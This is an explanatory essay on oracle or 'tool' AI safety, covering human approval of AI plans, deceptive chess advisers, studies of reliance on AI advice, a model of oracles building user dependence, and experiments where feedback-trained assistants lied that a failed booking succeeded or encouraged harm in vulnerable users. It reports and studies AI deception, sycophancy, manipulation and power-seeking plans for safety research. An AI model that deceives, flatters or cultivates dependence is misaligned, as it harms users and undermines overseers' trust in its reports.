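The evidence from learned world models partly supports both sides. Planners did exploit errors that nobody had noticed, but six of the thirteen combinations kept nearly all their good plans under the same kind of search, so a world model can be accurate enough for a particular planner and task. Turner's objection is most serious for a very capable planner with an enormous range of actions, like the one in Karnofsky's loop. Turner's alternative would be hard to combine with that loop, because it requires an AI with its own values, and Karnofsky wanted a tool without them.

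## Whether a person's approval makes the plan safe

Karnofsky accepted that a planning oracle would sometimes rank a bad plan first. His safeguard was the user, who reads the plan and decides whether to carry it out. This works only if the user can tell a bad plan from a good one, and only as long as people leave the decision with the user.

### Reading a plan and reading its summary

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints this part of his 2012 critique. Karnofsky expected people to use a far more capable tool the way drivers use Google Maps. He thought they could look through its reasoning without fearing that it was misleading them, and find out what a value function would recommend before building that function into an agent.

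*Tools versus agents* illustrates the benefit of requiring a person's approval. Suppose people ask for a way to prevent human suffering, and the highest-scoring plan is to kill everyone, followed by a plan to cure every disease. An agent would carry out the first plan, whereas a tool would display both, and its users would choose the second and learn that the value function needed fixing.

Yudkowsky replied that the user sees an explanation of the plan, and the program has to choose that explanation by some standard too. Without a good explanation, the user has to take the advice on trust, as in Yudkowsky's examples of the chess computer and the cancer protein. Adding "the plan should be understandable" to the value function makes the program search again for messages that produce the right reaction.

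Armstrong similarly argued that a dangerous plan would consist of steps such as running a certain algorithm, funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician, or simply typing a series of commands, with nothing labelled "kill all humans". Users would depend on the summary to know what these steps were for. They couldn't choose a good way of summarising by comparing samples, because they would need to know what the summarised plans really did. They could practise on toy problems, but success there wouldn't guarantee accurate summaries of plans that affect everyone's future.

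A commenter objected that Armstrong was assuming an opaque machine, when programmers could read the internal workings of many AI systems of the time and use simpler AIs to monitor more complicated ones. Karnofsky had also hoped for this kind of transparency but later became less confident. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he no longer thought the distinction between tools and agents explained why so few experts worried about advanced AI. He added in the longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, that modern machine learning seemed to make transparency extremely hard to achieve.

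A user can also abandon a plan halfway. People following a plan that began "kill Abdul, then kill Beatrice" would soon give up, so the plan would fail. Armstrong argued that an oracle that takes this into account will favour plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. A commenter noted that the same pressure could make plans more reasonable, since a plan that people would refuse scores badly. Whether it does depends on how well people understand the plan they are agreeing to.

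### A powerful plan is dangerous whoever carries it out

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* presents a partly fictional conversation with John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, about an oracle that people ask for a cancer cure. Wentworth asks the reader to imagine a list of all possible plans, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most plans fail, and most of those that work involve gaining resources and power, because these help with almost any difficult goal. Most ways of gaining resources and power harm people, because human values are complicated and few plans happen to respect them.

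This argument applies even if the oracle doesn't want anything. Wentworth thinks the hard part is finding a plan that works and is also safe, and that this is equally hard whether a machine or a person carries it out.

The obvious answer is to read the plans and reject the bad ones. An invented example shows why that may not be enough. Suppose an inspector approves every acceptable plan and wrongly approves a fraction e of the dangerous ones. If a fraction g of the oracle's plans are acceptable, then

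share of approved plans that are acceptable = g / (g + (1 − g) × e)

If an inspector misses 1% of dangerous plans and half of all plans are acceptable, 99% of the approved plans are acceptable. If only one plan in 1,000 is acceptable, that share falls to 9%. To raise it to 90%, the inspector could miss no more than about one dangerous plan in 9,000. Wentworth's argument gives a reason to expect g, the proportion of plans that are acceptable, to be small for ambitious goals, but it doesn't estimate how small.

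Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that the argument proves too much. He replaced "cure cancer" with a range of tasks, from beating a grandmaster at chess to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for each task, yet chess programs beat grandmasters without seeking power. People are poorly adapted to many kinds of abstract thinking, so Ngo thought a machine might surpass them at science while remaining much worse at taking over the world.

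One reply was that chess programs are safe because programmers can describe everything the program is allowed to do. An oracle that knew about the outside world might recommend drugging the opponent. This suggests that whether people can specify the allowed outputs is a more useful test than how hard the problem is. People can restrict an oracle to legal chess moves or formal proofs, but they can't list every acceptable way to found a company. Curing cancer is somewhere in between, since proposing a molecule is a narrower task than directing a research programme.

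Another commenter doubted that people would often have a complete plan to approve. A plan for a series of experiments would need a branch for every possible result, and the researchers might have to rethink the whole subject after a surprising one. Even a full plan for a chess game is too large to write down. An oracle that faced a hard enough problem would therefore have four possible outputs:

- a report that it found no plan
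- a report that it ran out of time or memory
- a plan to run another machine that makes decisions as events unfold
- a request for constant updates, so that it can recommend one step at a time

The first two cases are useless. In the third case, the user approves an agent, and in the fourth, the user carries out an agent's decisions without knowing their consequences. The commenter conceded that a cancer cure might not need this if a huge amount of fast trial and error were enough.

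Armstrong had reached a similar conclusion in 2014, in *Tools want to become agents*. The best plan uses the resources available to the oracle's controller as effectively as possible, and the oracle is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act.

### Answers that the truth determines

Some defenders of oracles argue that a truthful oracle can't adapt its answers to steer people, because the truth determines what it says. A commenter on *Tools versus agents* described a "Math Oracle" that takes a set of axioms and a statement and searches for a proof or disproof as fast as it can. After each problem, its operators restore it to its original state. It has no information about people, and its verdict is either correct or not. Another commenter pointed out that such an oracle can't help with engineering until people teach it physics, and that teaching it about people would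 bring back some of the danger.

A participant in the same discussion argued that a tool, too, only has to report correctly which plans score highest. This is true of a planning oracle that uses action scores and a fixed format. An oracle that uses message scores will choose its plan partly for the reader's reaction, even if everything it prints is true.

The facts also don't determine what a company should do until someone supplies a value function. So a truthful planning oracle with a fixed format has no reason to manipulate its user, but the plan it reports may still be dangerous for the reasons Wentworth gives.

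### When checking is easier than planning

For some questions, people can check an answer far more easily than they can find one. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, credits Bostrom with this point. Suppose a delivery company wants a round trip of less than 2,000 kilometres through 30 towns. There are about 4.4 × 10^30 possible round trips, but anyone can check a proposed one by adding up 30 distances.

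That check doesn't show that the trip is the shortest, which is much harder to establish. It also covers only the requirement the company stated, so the route may be short enough and still send lorries past a school. A laboratory can test whether a new protein kills cancer cells without understanding why, but it may need ten years to find out whether the protein damages the heart over that period.

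Checking is therefore most useful when a test is quick, covers everything that matters, and does no lasting harm if the plan fails. Tests of many political and economic plans meet none of these conditions.

Bostrom also suggested that people could run expensive checks on a random sample of answers. If an oracle gives 1,000 answers and 30 are bad, checking 100 at random will find at least one bad answer about 96% of the time. If only one answer is bad, the chance of finding it is 10%. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that an oracle is often wrong, but it would probably miss a single disastrous answer.

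### Letting designers look at the simulated future

Instead of reading a description of a plan, people could inspect the future that it is supposed to produce. Hibbard, in *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, proposed this in 2012 as a way to test designs for AI agents. His system first learns a world model from records of people and their surroundings. To avoid the danger of letting the learning program experiment on the world, many separate AIs of about human ability interact with people while it only watches. It then chooses the single program that best explains the record h:

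best program = argmax over q of P(h | q) × 4^(−length of q)

Here q is a candidate program, P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the record h, and the length of q is measured in bits. Each extra bit divides a program's starting probability by four, so the system gives shorter explanations a higher starting probability.

Next, the system places the proposed agent in this simulated world and runs it several times, up to a fixed date. Designers can then explore the results on a map, move forwards and backwards in time, and calculate statistics such as people's future health and wealth. Hibbard wanted designers to see the future that the agent would be trying to create, so that they could find faults in its value function. He didn't expect the forecasts to be accurate.

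The designers may look at the simulation only after it has finished. Otherwise, the simulated agent could offer to work for them in the real world if they changed the simulation in its favour. For the same reason, the agent's value function assigns no value to anything after the end date. Hibbard thought that these rules removed the motive for a bribe, but he didn't claim to have proved it. He considered the users a greater risk, because they might be tempted to modify the system to act in the real world on their behalf.

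The proposal would help most with faults that are visible in the simulation, such as a future in which people are poor or absent. It can't reveal errors in the world model, because the display uses the same model. If designers keep changing the value function until the future looks right, they are themselves searching for a world that passes inspection, which is the problem with marketing worlds.

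### Chess advisers that may be lying

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes a test of whether people can use advice from a much more capable machine that may be hostile. A chess player receives advice throughout a game from one oracle, which is either friendly and trying to help the player win, or deceptive and trying to make the player lose. The player knows the probability of each type but not which one is giving the advice. Deceptive oracles are common enough that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it.

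The player, the opponent and both kinds of oracle would all be machines at first, while the oracles were being trained. People could take the player's place later. The player would choose a move before seeing the advice, then either keep it or switch to a suggested one, so researchers could see whether the advice had any influence. If the best strategy were to ignore the oracle whenever the chance that it was friendly was below 40%, that would be bad news. A threshold of 20% would be better. If players did best by following only the advice they understood, this would suggest that people should demand understandable plans from more powerful oracles.

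Blindly following an untrustworthy adviser can sometimes be sensible. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors, and an oracle knows which door but has a 15% chance of being friendly. Following its advice gives at least a 15% chance of winning, compared with 10% for guessing. The situation is similar for a chess player in a nearly hopeless position, so Miller and colleagues wanted to identify and exclude such cases.

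They expected the deceptive oracle to need a good understanding of human psychology. An obviously bad move would give it away, so it would have to suggest moves that look good and fail a few turns later. The friendly oracle would have a similar problem, because the best moves sometimes look strange to people, and the deceptive oracle can copy any reassurance the friendly one gives.

No one appears to have trained these machine players. The nearest trials were two informal games in 2023, with people as the advisers. *Deception Chess* describes the first, in which Alex, a weak player, played a computer stronger than he was but weaker than his three advisers. One adviser was honest and two were trying to make him lose.

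Alex won. He judged the moves instead of trying to work out who was honest, and he found it much easier to recognise a good move than to think of one. But he was 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had given mostly good advice to gain his trust and planned to betray him later, but the game ended first. The liar also saved Alex from a serious mistake by warning that his queen could get trapped. The liar had made up this danger, but it turned out to be real. The group rejected a strong move from the honest adviser because it looked suspicious, as Miller and colleagues had feared.

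In the second game, the player was new to chess and the advisers were much stronger than the first group. He lost after following a deceptive suggestion that the honest adviser called a terrible blunder. Time was running out, and he couldn't follow explanations that went more than a move or two ahead. He had also misread the notation and didn't know there were two liars. Two games can't establish a success rate, but they suggest that checking advice gets harder as the gap in skill widens. A powerful oracle would be much further ahead of its users than any of these advisers were.

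### How people respond to right and wrong advice

Larger experiments have tested advice from AI systems on ordinary tasks. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A user who protects an oracle's designers from its mistakes has to reject its incorrect advice without also rejecting its correct advice.

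In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was correct in 75% of trials. One group saw only its overall advice, while another also saw separate advice based on each type of input, with written explanations.

| | Overall advice only | Separate advice and explanations added |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode incorrect advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Followed or overrode appropriately, all trials | 61.8% | 66.9% |

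The score in the last row improved because people followed the AI more often and it was usually right. They became worse at catching its mistakes. Someone who followed every piece of advice without reading it would have scored 75% on this measure, higher than either group's score.

The extra information raises the rate of following correct advice by 9.6 percentage points and lowers the rate of overriding incorrect advice by 8.4. If people responded in the same way to a less accurate AI, the information would do harm when the AI was right less than 8.4 / (9.6 + 8.4), or about 47%, of the time. An oracle whose wide search mostly selects overrated plans could easily be right less often than that.

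Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. When the suggestion was wrong, people without AI experience switched 73.3% of the time if it came with a written explanation. Experienced users switched to the wrong answer most often when shown bar charts, at 59.0%. They were also no better at accepting good advice. When the first choice was wrong and the AI was right, experienced users switched 47.1% of the time and the others 51.0%.

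Researchers at the MIT Media Lab tested deliberate deception by asking nearly 600 people to judge whether news headlines were true, both before and after an honest or deceptive AI gave its verdict. Some also saw the AI's reasons. They found that deceptive reasoning amplified misinformation. This is closer to the situation that worries Yudkowsky, because the deceptive AI produced its explanations to support a false answer.

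People don't always follow persuasive-looking advice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports a pension experiment with 400 participants, in which adding a written rationale made no detectable difference to how closely they followed the AI's recommendation. How far they ended up from the recommendation depended mainly on how far away they had started. Each extra unit of distance at the start was associated with an extra 0.925 units at the end, so people who started far from the recommendation mostly stayed there. This reluctance to move gives people some protection against bad advice, but it also keeps them from benefiting as much from good advice.

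Researchers can avoid some of these effects by having the person and the AI make separate judgements and then combining them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that this improves accuracy. However, the person must be able to form a useful opinion without help, and users can't do that when an oracle proposes an unfamiliar protein.

### Why users may stop making the decision

Gwern's essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that people will remove the human step even if that step makes the system safer. One reason is speed. Suppose an AI takes nine hours to prepare a plan and a person takes one hour to review it. If engineers make the AI 100 times faster, it needs only 5.4 minutes, and the review takes up 92% of the roughly 65-minute process. Dropping the review would then make the process about 12 times faster, whereas before the improvement it would have saved only a tenth of the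 time.

The person may also start to make the results worse. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the computer suggested moves and the person chose among them. From about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. Players still contributed, but mainly by preparing openings.

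Users also lose the skills they need to check the advice, as drivers who always follow satellite navigation lose the ability to find their own way, and they may end up approving everything. Most customers want the result more than the advice. A passenger would rather be taken to their destination than given good directions, and a human trader can't act in time on a stock recommendation that is valid for a few microseconds.

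Gwern adds that agents should become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think. An agent can also do anything a tool can by not acting, so the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool. This argument assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and it concerns performance, not safety. Karnofsky answered that a tool can recommend collecting more data and leave people to approve it, which keeps some of the benefit but brings back the delay of waiting for approval.

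Karnofsky had also argued that most software naturally works as a tool. Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky had noticed only the software that people interact with, since computers reassign memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without anyone's approval. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding its behaviour, might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool, though he still thought tools had some potential.

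As late as 2023, people disagreed about which forecast was proving correct, because general-purpose language models still mostly answered questions. By 2026 the direction is much clearer, with AI agents completing long software projects and writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the shift to the companies' business interests and user demand, as Gwern predicted. Many people still use the same models as advisers, so the human step has not disappeared. It has persisted most where users want to make the decision themselves or where a mistake would be expensive.

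### The case for studying oracles anyway

Steven Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019) accepts that people will have an incentive to build agents, but denies that this makes research on oracles pointless. Oracles could help their designers build better oracles, or eventually a safe agent. Byrnes also argues that some unsafe design will always be more powerful than the safe ones, so society will have to agree to stop somewhere. He suggests stopping at oracles, which could already provide most of the benefits.

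An agreement might also be easier to enforce at that point. A rule that advanced AIs may only display pixels on a screen is simple enough for outside auditors to check, but a rule that agents must have a "low impact" is not. Byrnes also expected that turning an oracle into a dangerous agent would be harder for a rogue employee than turning a safe agent into one, though probably not by much. The difference could be very small, judging by Tallinn's short "master" program, which queries an oracle and acts on the answers.

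Critics replied that a company could obey the rule without gaining any safety by keeping a person at the screen who approves everything. They also expected companies to describe each new system as too narrow for the rule to apply. Byrnes assumed that researchers had solved the technical problem of making oracles honest, and in 2022 he added a note that the article contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking. The argument for an enforceable boundary depends on auditors checking what the person at the screen does, whether or not oracles are competitive.

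## Advice repeated over a long relationship

People usually consult a useful adviser more than once. If an oracle's value function covers months or years, the futures it compares include the person's later questions and what they do with the answers. A message can then score highly because it makes the oracle's later messages more influential.

Suppose the patients in the clinic example return every month. At first, the best honest message recommends the moderate treatment and produces an average of 65. A few friendly, reassuring conversations would raise the share who accept the strict treatment from 30% to 90%, and recommending it would then average 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92. An oracle that scores messages over a whole year therefore has a reason to use the first visits to build trust, even if those conversations do nothing directly for the patients' health. The patients end up healthier,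 but they may also follow 90% of the oracle's wrong recommendations.

### Reliance that grows with use

Oberman (2026) argues in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* that people are free to ignore any single answer from an oracle, but use this freedom less over time. The paper is replying to the usual argument that oracles are safe because people can ignore them. For example, someone who finds that an assistant's driving directions are usually right stops checking them, and a year later follows every turn. Their goals haven't changed, but they have lost the habit of overruling the advice.

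The August 2026 paper turns this into a mathematical model. Reliance, written ε, is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the oracle's advice. In each round, the person does what the message directs with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done without it. Reliance then changes:

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η measures how strongly the message builds dependence. It is zero for a plain answer and higher for a flattering or especially engaging one. The equation multiplies η by 1 − ε because a person who already follows most of the advice has little independence left to lose. The symbol δ is the share of existing reliance that fades each round. For example, if ε is 0.2, η is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, reliance after the next round is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.27. If every message builds dependence at this rate, reliance approaches η/(η + δ), or two-thirds.

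The oracle's reward is the user's approval, and in each round it chooses between two kinds of message:

approval for the most helpful answer = q + αε

approval for a dependence-building message = q − c + αε

The helpful answer earns q and has an η of zero. The other message earns c fewer points of approval because it is slightly less useful, but it raises reliance. The term αε is extra approval from a user who already defers to the oracle and so questions the same answer less and rates it more highly. Oberman assumes this effect and does not estimate its size.

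The oracle adds up approval over all the rounds, multiplying it by a discount factor γ once for each round of delay. A higher γ gives more weight to later approval. At γ = 0.95, a point of approval 14 rounds from now counts for about half as much as a point today.

### When building dependence pays

A dependence-building message costs c now and raises reliance in the next round by η(1 − ε). If the oracle gives only helpful answers after that, the extra reliance shrinks by a factor of 1 − δ each round. The message's total later benefit is therefore

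αη(1 − ε) × [γ + γ²(1 − δ) + γ³(1 − δ)² + …] = αηγ(1 − ε) / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

The benefit is largest when reliance is zero. Setting ε to zero and requiring the benefit to exceed c gives αηγ > c − cγ(1 − δ), which rearranges to γ > γ*, where

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

This is the patience threshold. At or below it, an oracle does best by always giving the most helpful answer, and any existing reliance on it fades if δ is above zero. Above the threshold, an oracle that starts with no reliance on it gains by creating some.

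When reliance doesn't fade, Oberman also proves what the best schedule looks like. Moving a dependence-building message one round earlier starts the benefit sooner, so it is best to send all such messages at the beginning. Each one has less independence left to work on than the last. The oracle stops when reliance reaches

ε̂ = 1 − c(1 − γ) / (αηγ)

and gives helpful answers from then on. When reliance does fade, the oracle may never stop. In one case that the paper computes, with η = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, it builds dependence in every round and reliance settles at two-thirds.

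The paper's main example uses α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0. The threshold is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909, so an oracle with γ = 0.95 is patient enough to build dependence in an unlimited relationship. Now suppose that every session ends after a fixed number of rounds and reliance returns to zero. In a 15-round session, a dependence-building message in the first round can raise approval in only 14 later rounds. The benefit is

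0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) = 0.0973

which is less than the cost of 0.1. A sixteenth round raises the benefit to 0.1020, and the message pays. Applying the same formulas to longer relationships gives the following results:

| Length of session | Benefit of a dependence-building message in round 1 | Number the oracle sends | Final reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 rounds | 0.097 | 0 | 0% |
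| 16 rounds | 0.102 | 1 | 1% |
| 30 rounds | 0.147 | 12 | 11% |
| No limit | 0.190 | 64 | 47% |

The change occurs exactly between 15 and 16 rounds, but its immediate effect is tiny, since the oracle sends only one such message and gains 0.002 points. The danger comes from much longer relationships and greater patience. With no limit on length and γ = 0.99, reliance would reach about 90%.

These numbers are illustrative, and small changes to them can reverse the result. If reliance faded by 5% each round, the patience threshold would rise to 0.952, and the oracle with γ = 0.95 would always give the helpful answer. Nobody has measured α, c, η and δ for a real product, so the 15-round limit is not a recommendation for one.

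### What launch checks, caps and resets achieve

Oberman measures a person's control by the value they can guarantee for themselves whatever the oracle says, judged by the preferences they started with. In the example, the person can do a hard task worth 1 or an easy one worth 0, and would always choose the hard task alone. Both of the oracle's usual messages recommend the easy one. The person can therefore guarantee an average of only 1 − ε per round. The paper compares three safeguards by this standard:

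| Safeguard | Limits the loss of future control | Removes the incentive to build dependence | Undoes harm already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check at launch | No | No | No |
| Fixed cap on reliance | Yes | Not if reliance can still grow below the cap | No |
| Regular reset of reliance | Not in general | Yes, if sessions are short enough | No |

The launch check confirms that the person's reliance is low and that no message can change a larger share of their behaviour than the share of advice they currently follow. Every message passes the second test, because a person who follows 10% of the advice changes at most 10% of their behaviour in response. If reliance rises to 90%, messages with nine times the effect still pass. For any starting reliance below 100% and any limit on the loss below 100%, there is an oracle that gives enough weight to the distant future to exceed the limit.

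This result depends partly on how the paper defines the check. A stricter test could compare each message's effect with the level certified at launch, and some messages would begin to fail as reliance grew. But the operators would have to keep measuring reliance, which makes the test a continuing safeguard. It would also miss messages that build dependence while recommending what the person was going to do anyway, because these make later messages more influential without changing behaviour at the time.

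A fixed cap keeps ε below some level ε̄ however the conversation goes. For example, an employer could have staff decide half of all cases without consulting the oracle, so that its advice could never determine more than half of their decisions. Oberman proves that the loss of control is then at most

ε̄ / (1 − γ)²

when each round is worth between 0 and 1. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because the oracle can divert the person in every round, and the other because each diversion can spoil all the rounds after it. At γ = 0.95, the most a person could gain over the whole relationship is 20 points. A 1% cap limits the loss to 4 of them, but a 5% cap gives a limit of 20, which rules nothing out. The worst case is often much milder than this. In the example with two tasks, a 5% cap allows a loss of only 1 point.

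A cap on reliance doesn't stop the oracle from building dependence up to that cap, and it can't reverse what the oracle has already caused. If someone owns a family farm, the oracle recommends selling it every round, and they have a 5% chance of following that advice each time, the chance that they still own the farm after 50 rounds is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Lowering reliance to zero after the sale won't bring the farm back. The cap does limit the expected loss measured from launch, because that measure discounts later rounds, but it doesn't similarly protect the person's position many years later.

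Resets work by ending the relationship before an investment in reliance has paid for itself. For sessions that start with no reliance, the longest safe session is

1 + ln ε̂ / ln γ

rounds, which is 15.6 in the example. The oracle then has no reason to build dependence, but the reset puts no general limit on how much a person relies on it. If people start each session already following 60% of the advice, reliance is high from the first round, and an oracle that did build dependence could raise it to 65% by the fifteenth.

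In the model, a reset restores the person's reliance to its starting level. In practice, engineers can erase an oracle's record of someone, but the person will still remember past sessions. If their trust carries over and the oracle's reward includes later sessions, building dependence can still increase that reward. Designers would therefore also have to limit the reward to the current session. An episodic oracle, which is rewarded for one answer at a time, gets no reward from the later effects of reliance.

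Both safeguards make the oracle less useful. A cap limits good advice as well as bad, and an oracle that forgets a patient's history after every session will give worse medical advice.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, a user's reliance depends on how strongly messages build dependence, regardless of whether the advice is good. Real users may trust an adviser less after it makes a serious mistake. Oberman leaves this effect out to get a guarantee that holds however useful the advice is. The model is therefore better suited to finding conditions under which a safeguard works than to predicting how much a typical person will rely on an oracle.

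The person in the model also either follows the advice or acts as if they hadn't read it. A driver who receives an unexpected direction might instead conclude that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. People who use advice in this way may keep more control than the person in the model does. People may also rely on an oracle for tax questions and ignore it on family matters, which a single value of ε can't represent.

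The model's more serious omission is the loss of skills that Gwern warned about. Its baseline for comparison is a person who could still do as well alone as on the first day. Skills can fade even if the oracle has no incentive to cause this, and reducing a doctor's reliance on the oracle would not restore them. The reduction could even do harm for a while, because the doctor would make more decisions with less ability.

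People can also disagree about whether losing control is always a harm. Suppose the oracle recommends the hard task every time. The person gets the full value of 1 in each round, but can still guarantee only 1 − ε if the oracle changes its advice. The paper counts this as lost control, following a tradition in political philosophy that regards people as unfree when somebody could interfere with them at will, even if nobody does. A reader who cares only about results would say the person has lost nothing so far. The paper credits a helpful oracle separately from the guarantee, so both readers can measure what they care about. If the oracle's future behaviour is uncertain, the lost guarantee matters on either view.

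Finally, the model assumes that what the person wants never changes. That makes it possible to measure losses by a single standard, but an adviser consulted for years may well change what the person wants.

### Training on users' approval

The clearest evidence that optimising for approval can produce manipulation comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. They had other language models play the users and rate its replies, and they repeatedly trained it to produce more of what those users liked.

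In one setting, a user asks for help with a booking, but the software returns an error that only the assistant can see. Users tend to give poor ratings when they hear about errors. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to make the user doubt whether the trip was a good idea. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in users who responded well to encouragement. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and other models of up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly.

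A model can learn to give harmful replies even when only a few users are vulnerable to them. When 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded such replies, the model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and treated the other 98% appropriately. The harm would barely change an average over all users.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, even up to three-quarters of the total, did little to reduce it in the therapy model, though the model's scores on safety tests improved. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting it led the model to replace its lies with subtler attempts to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often showed no change in models that had become manipulative.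 A check at launch can therefore miss manipulation even before users have come to rely on the system.

This is optimisation of the user, because training rewarded the model for getting a favourable reaction and it learned to deceive people to get one. But the conversations lasted only one or two steps. In exploratory runs of up to 10 steps, Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harmful behaviour, and training was unstable. Their experiments therefore don't show a model giving up approval now to gain influence later, which is the behaviour Oberman's threshold describes.

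In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their ideas too readily. OpenAI later said that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the reward that kept sycophancy in check. The update combined several changes, so the case doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed. It does suggest that training on approval can produce the effects seen in the simulated experiments in a widely used product. Like those experiments, the case concerns answers that users like immediately, and it provides no evidence of a plan to make them dependent.

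### Reliance in ordinary use

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of excessive deference in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Another model classified the conversations so that researchers didn't have to read them. It assessed whether replies could give users false beliefs, whether users handed moral judgements to the assistant, and whether they handed over personal decisions or actions.

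Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076%, which would be 76,000 a day at 100 million conversations a day. Moderate and severe cases together occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Some users asked for the exact words of romantic messages, sent them, and came back for more. A few later regretted it, saying the message "wasn't me".

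The study shows deference, but not what caused it. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow one person's reliance over months. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe signs rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't say whether the models or the users had changed, or whether different people had begun to leave ratings.

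The study also tested whether a typical training reward favours this behaviour. Claude wrote 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite deference, and a reward model trained to value helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness chose among them. The rate of disempowering answers changed little when the reward model had more replies to choose from. This is the study's only direct evidence about optimisation. It is fairly reassuring about that reward model, though it also means the reward model did little to discourage such answers.

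*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, September 2026) analysed about 140,000 messages that 52 people had donated from their own chat histories. The paper calls a language model an "oracle" when a user treats it as an authority on a personal question. Asking "what should I do this evening?" counts as oracle use, while asking for a list of options doesn't. The share of oracle requests rose steadily over nearly four years, and only 12 of the 52 people correctly named the role they gave the model most often. After seeing an analysis of their own messages, 19 said they intended to rely on the models less as oracles.

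The donated histories come from a small group of regular users and can't show why reliance grew. A study that is more informative on this point randomly assigned 1,015 people to talk for three weeks to a chatbot that agreed with them, challenged them, or did neither.

| Chatbot | Messages that used it as an oracle |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 5.4% |
| Challenging | 5.5% |
| Balanced | 4.4% |

A chatbot's behaviour therefore affects how much people rely on it, as assumed in the model of growing reliance. Oracle use rose significantly over the three weeks with the sycophantic chatbot, while the increase with the challenging one fell just short of significance. Flattery was no more effective than disagreement at increasing reliance. Both chatbots took a definite position on the user's situation, which may have encouraged people to ask for more verdicts. None of the chatbots had been trained to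 increase reliance, so these results are not evidence that a chatbot was optimising for it.

Oberman's model assumes that messages that build dependence earn less approval at first, which is why only a patient oracle sends them. Both studies suggest that this assumption may be too optimistic. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe signs of deference received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Cheng and colleagues asked 200 people to compare answers that gave a verdict with answers that left the judgement to the user. Participants preferred the verdicts, although they thought the other answers would do more to help them develop their own interpretation.

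If dependence-building messages earn more approval immediately, c is negative. Even an oracle rewarded for a single answer would then send them, so resetting it more often would not remove the incentive. Ratings of whole conversations are only indirect evidence of an immediate gain in approval, since people may approve of such conversations for other reasons. The experiments with simulated users also suggest such a gain, because manipulation appeared there without long-term planning. For current systems, changing what earns approval is probably more urgent than shortening the relationship.

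### Which version of the user should the value function serve?

A long series of conversations can change what someone wants as well as how often they take advice. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order her a burger. The assistant could follow either instruction and still claim to be doing what Alice wants.

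The problem is worse if the assistant can influence which future version of Alice it has to please. Calming her worries about her health may produce more satisfaction than encouraging her for years to eat vegetables. She would then be content with her diet, but the Alice who made the first request would be horrified.

*AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) repeats the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin's point that a system can make its predictions of someone's tastes more accurate by changing those tastes. If a streaming service keeps recommending a type of film, its prediction that the user will like it may become self-fulfilling, because people often come to like what they see repeatedly.

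Carroll and colleagues make the choice explicit by writing θ for a person's state of mind, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same event can receive different scores from different values of θ. A value function for a whole relationship therefore has the form

total = sum over rounds t of R(θ, what happens in round t)

where R is the score that the person would give in state θ. Somebody has to decide which θ to use in each round.

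Scoring each round by the person's preferences at the time rewards the system for making them easier to please. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates them at first and scores the first round −100, but they turn him into a believer, and he scores each later round +100. The total over three rounds is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system scores higher by converting him than by leaving him alone.

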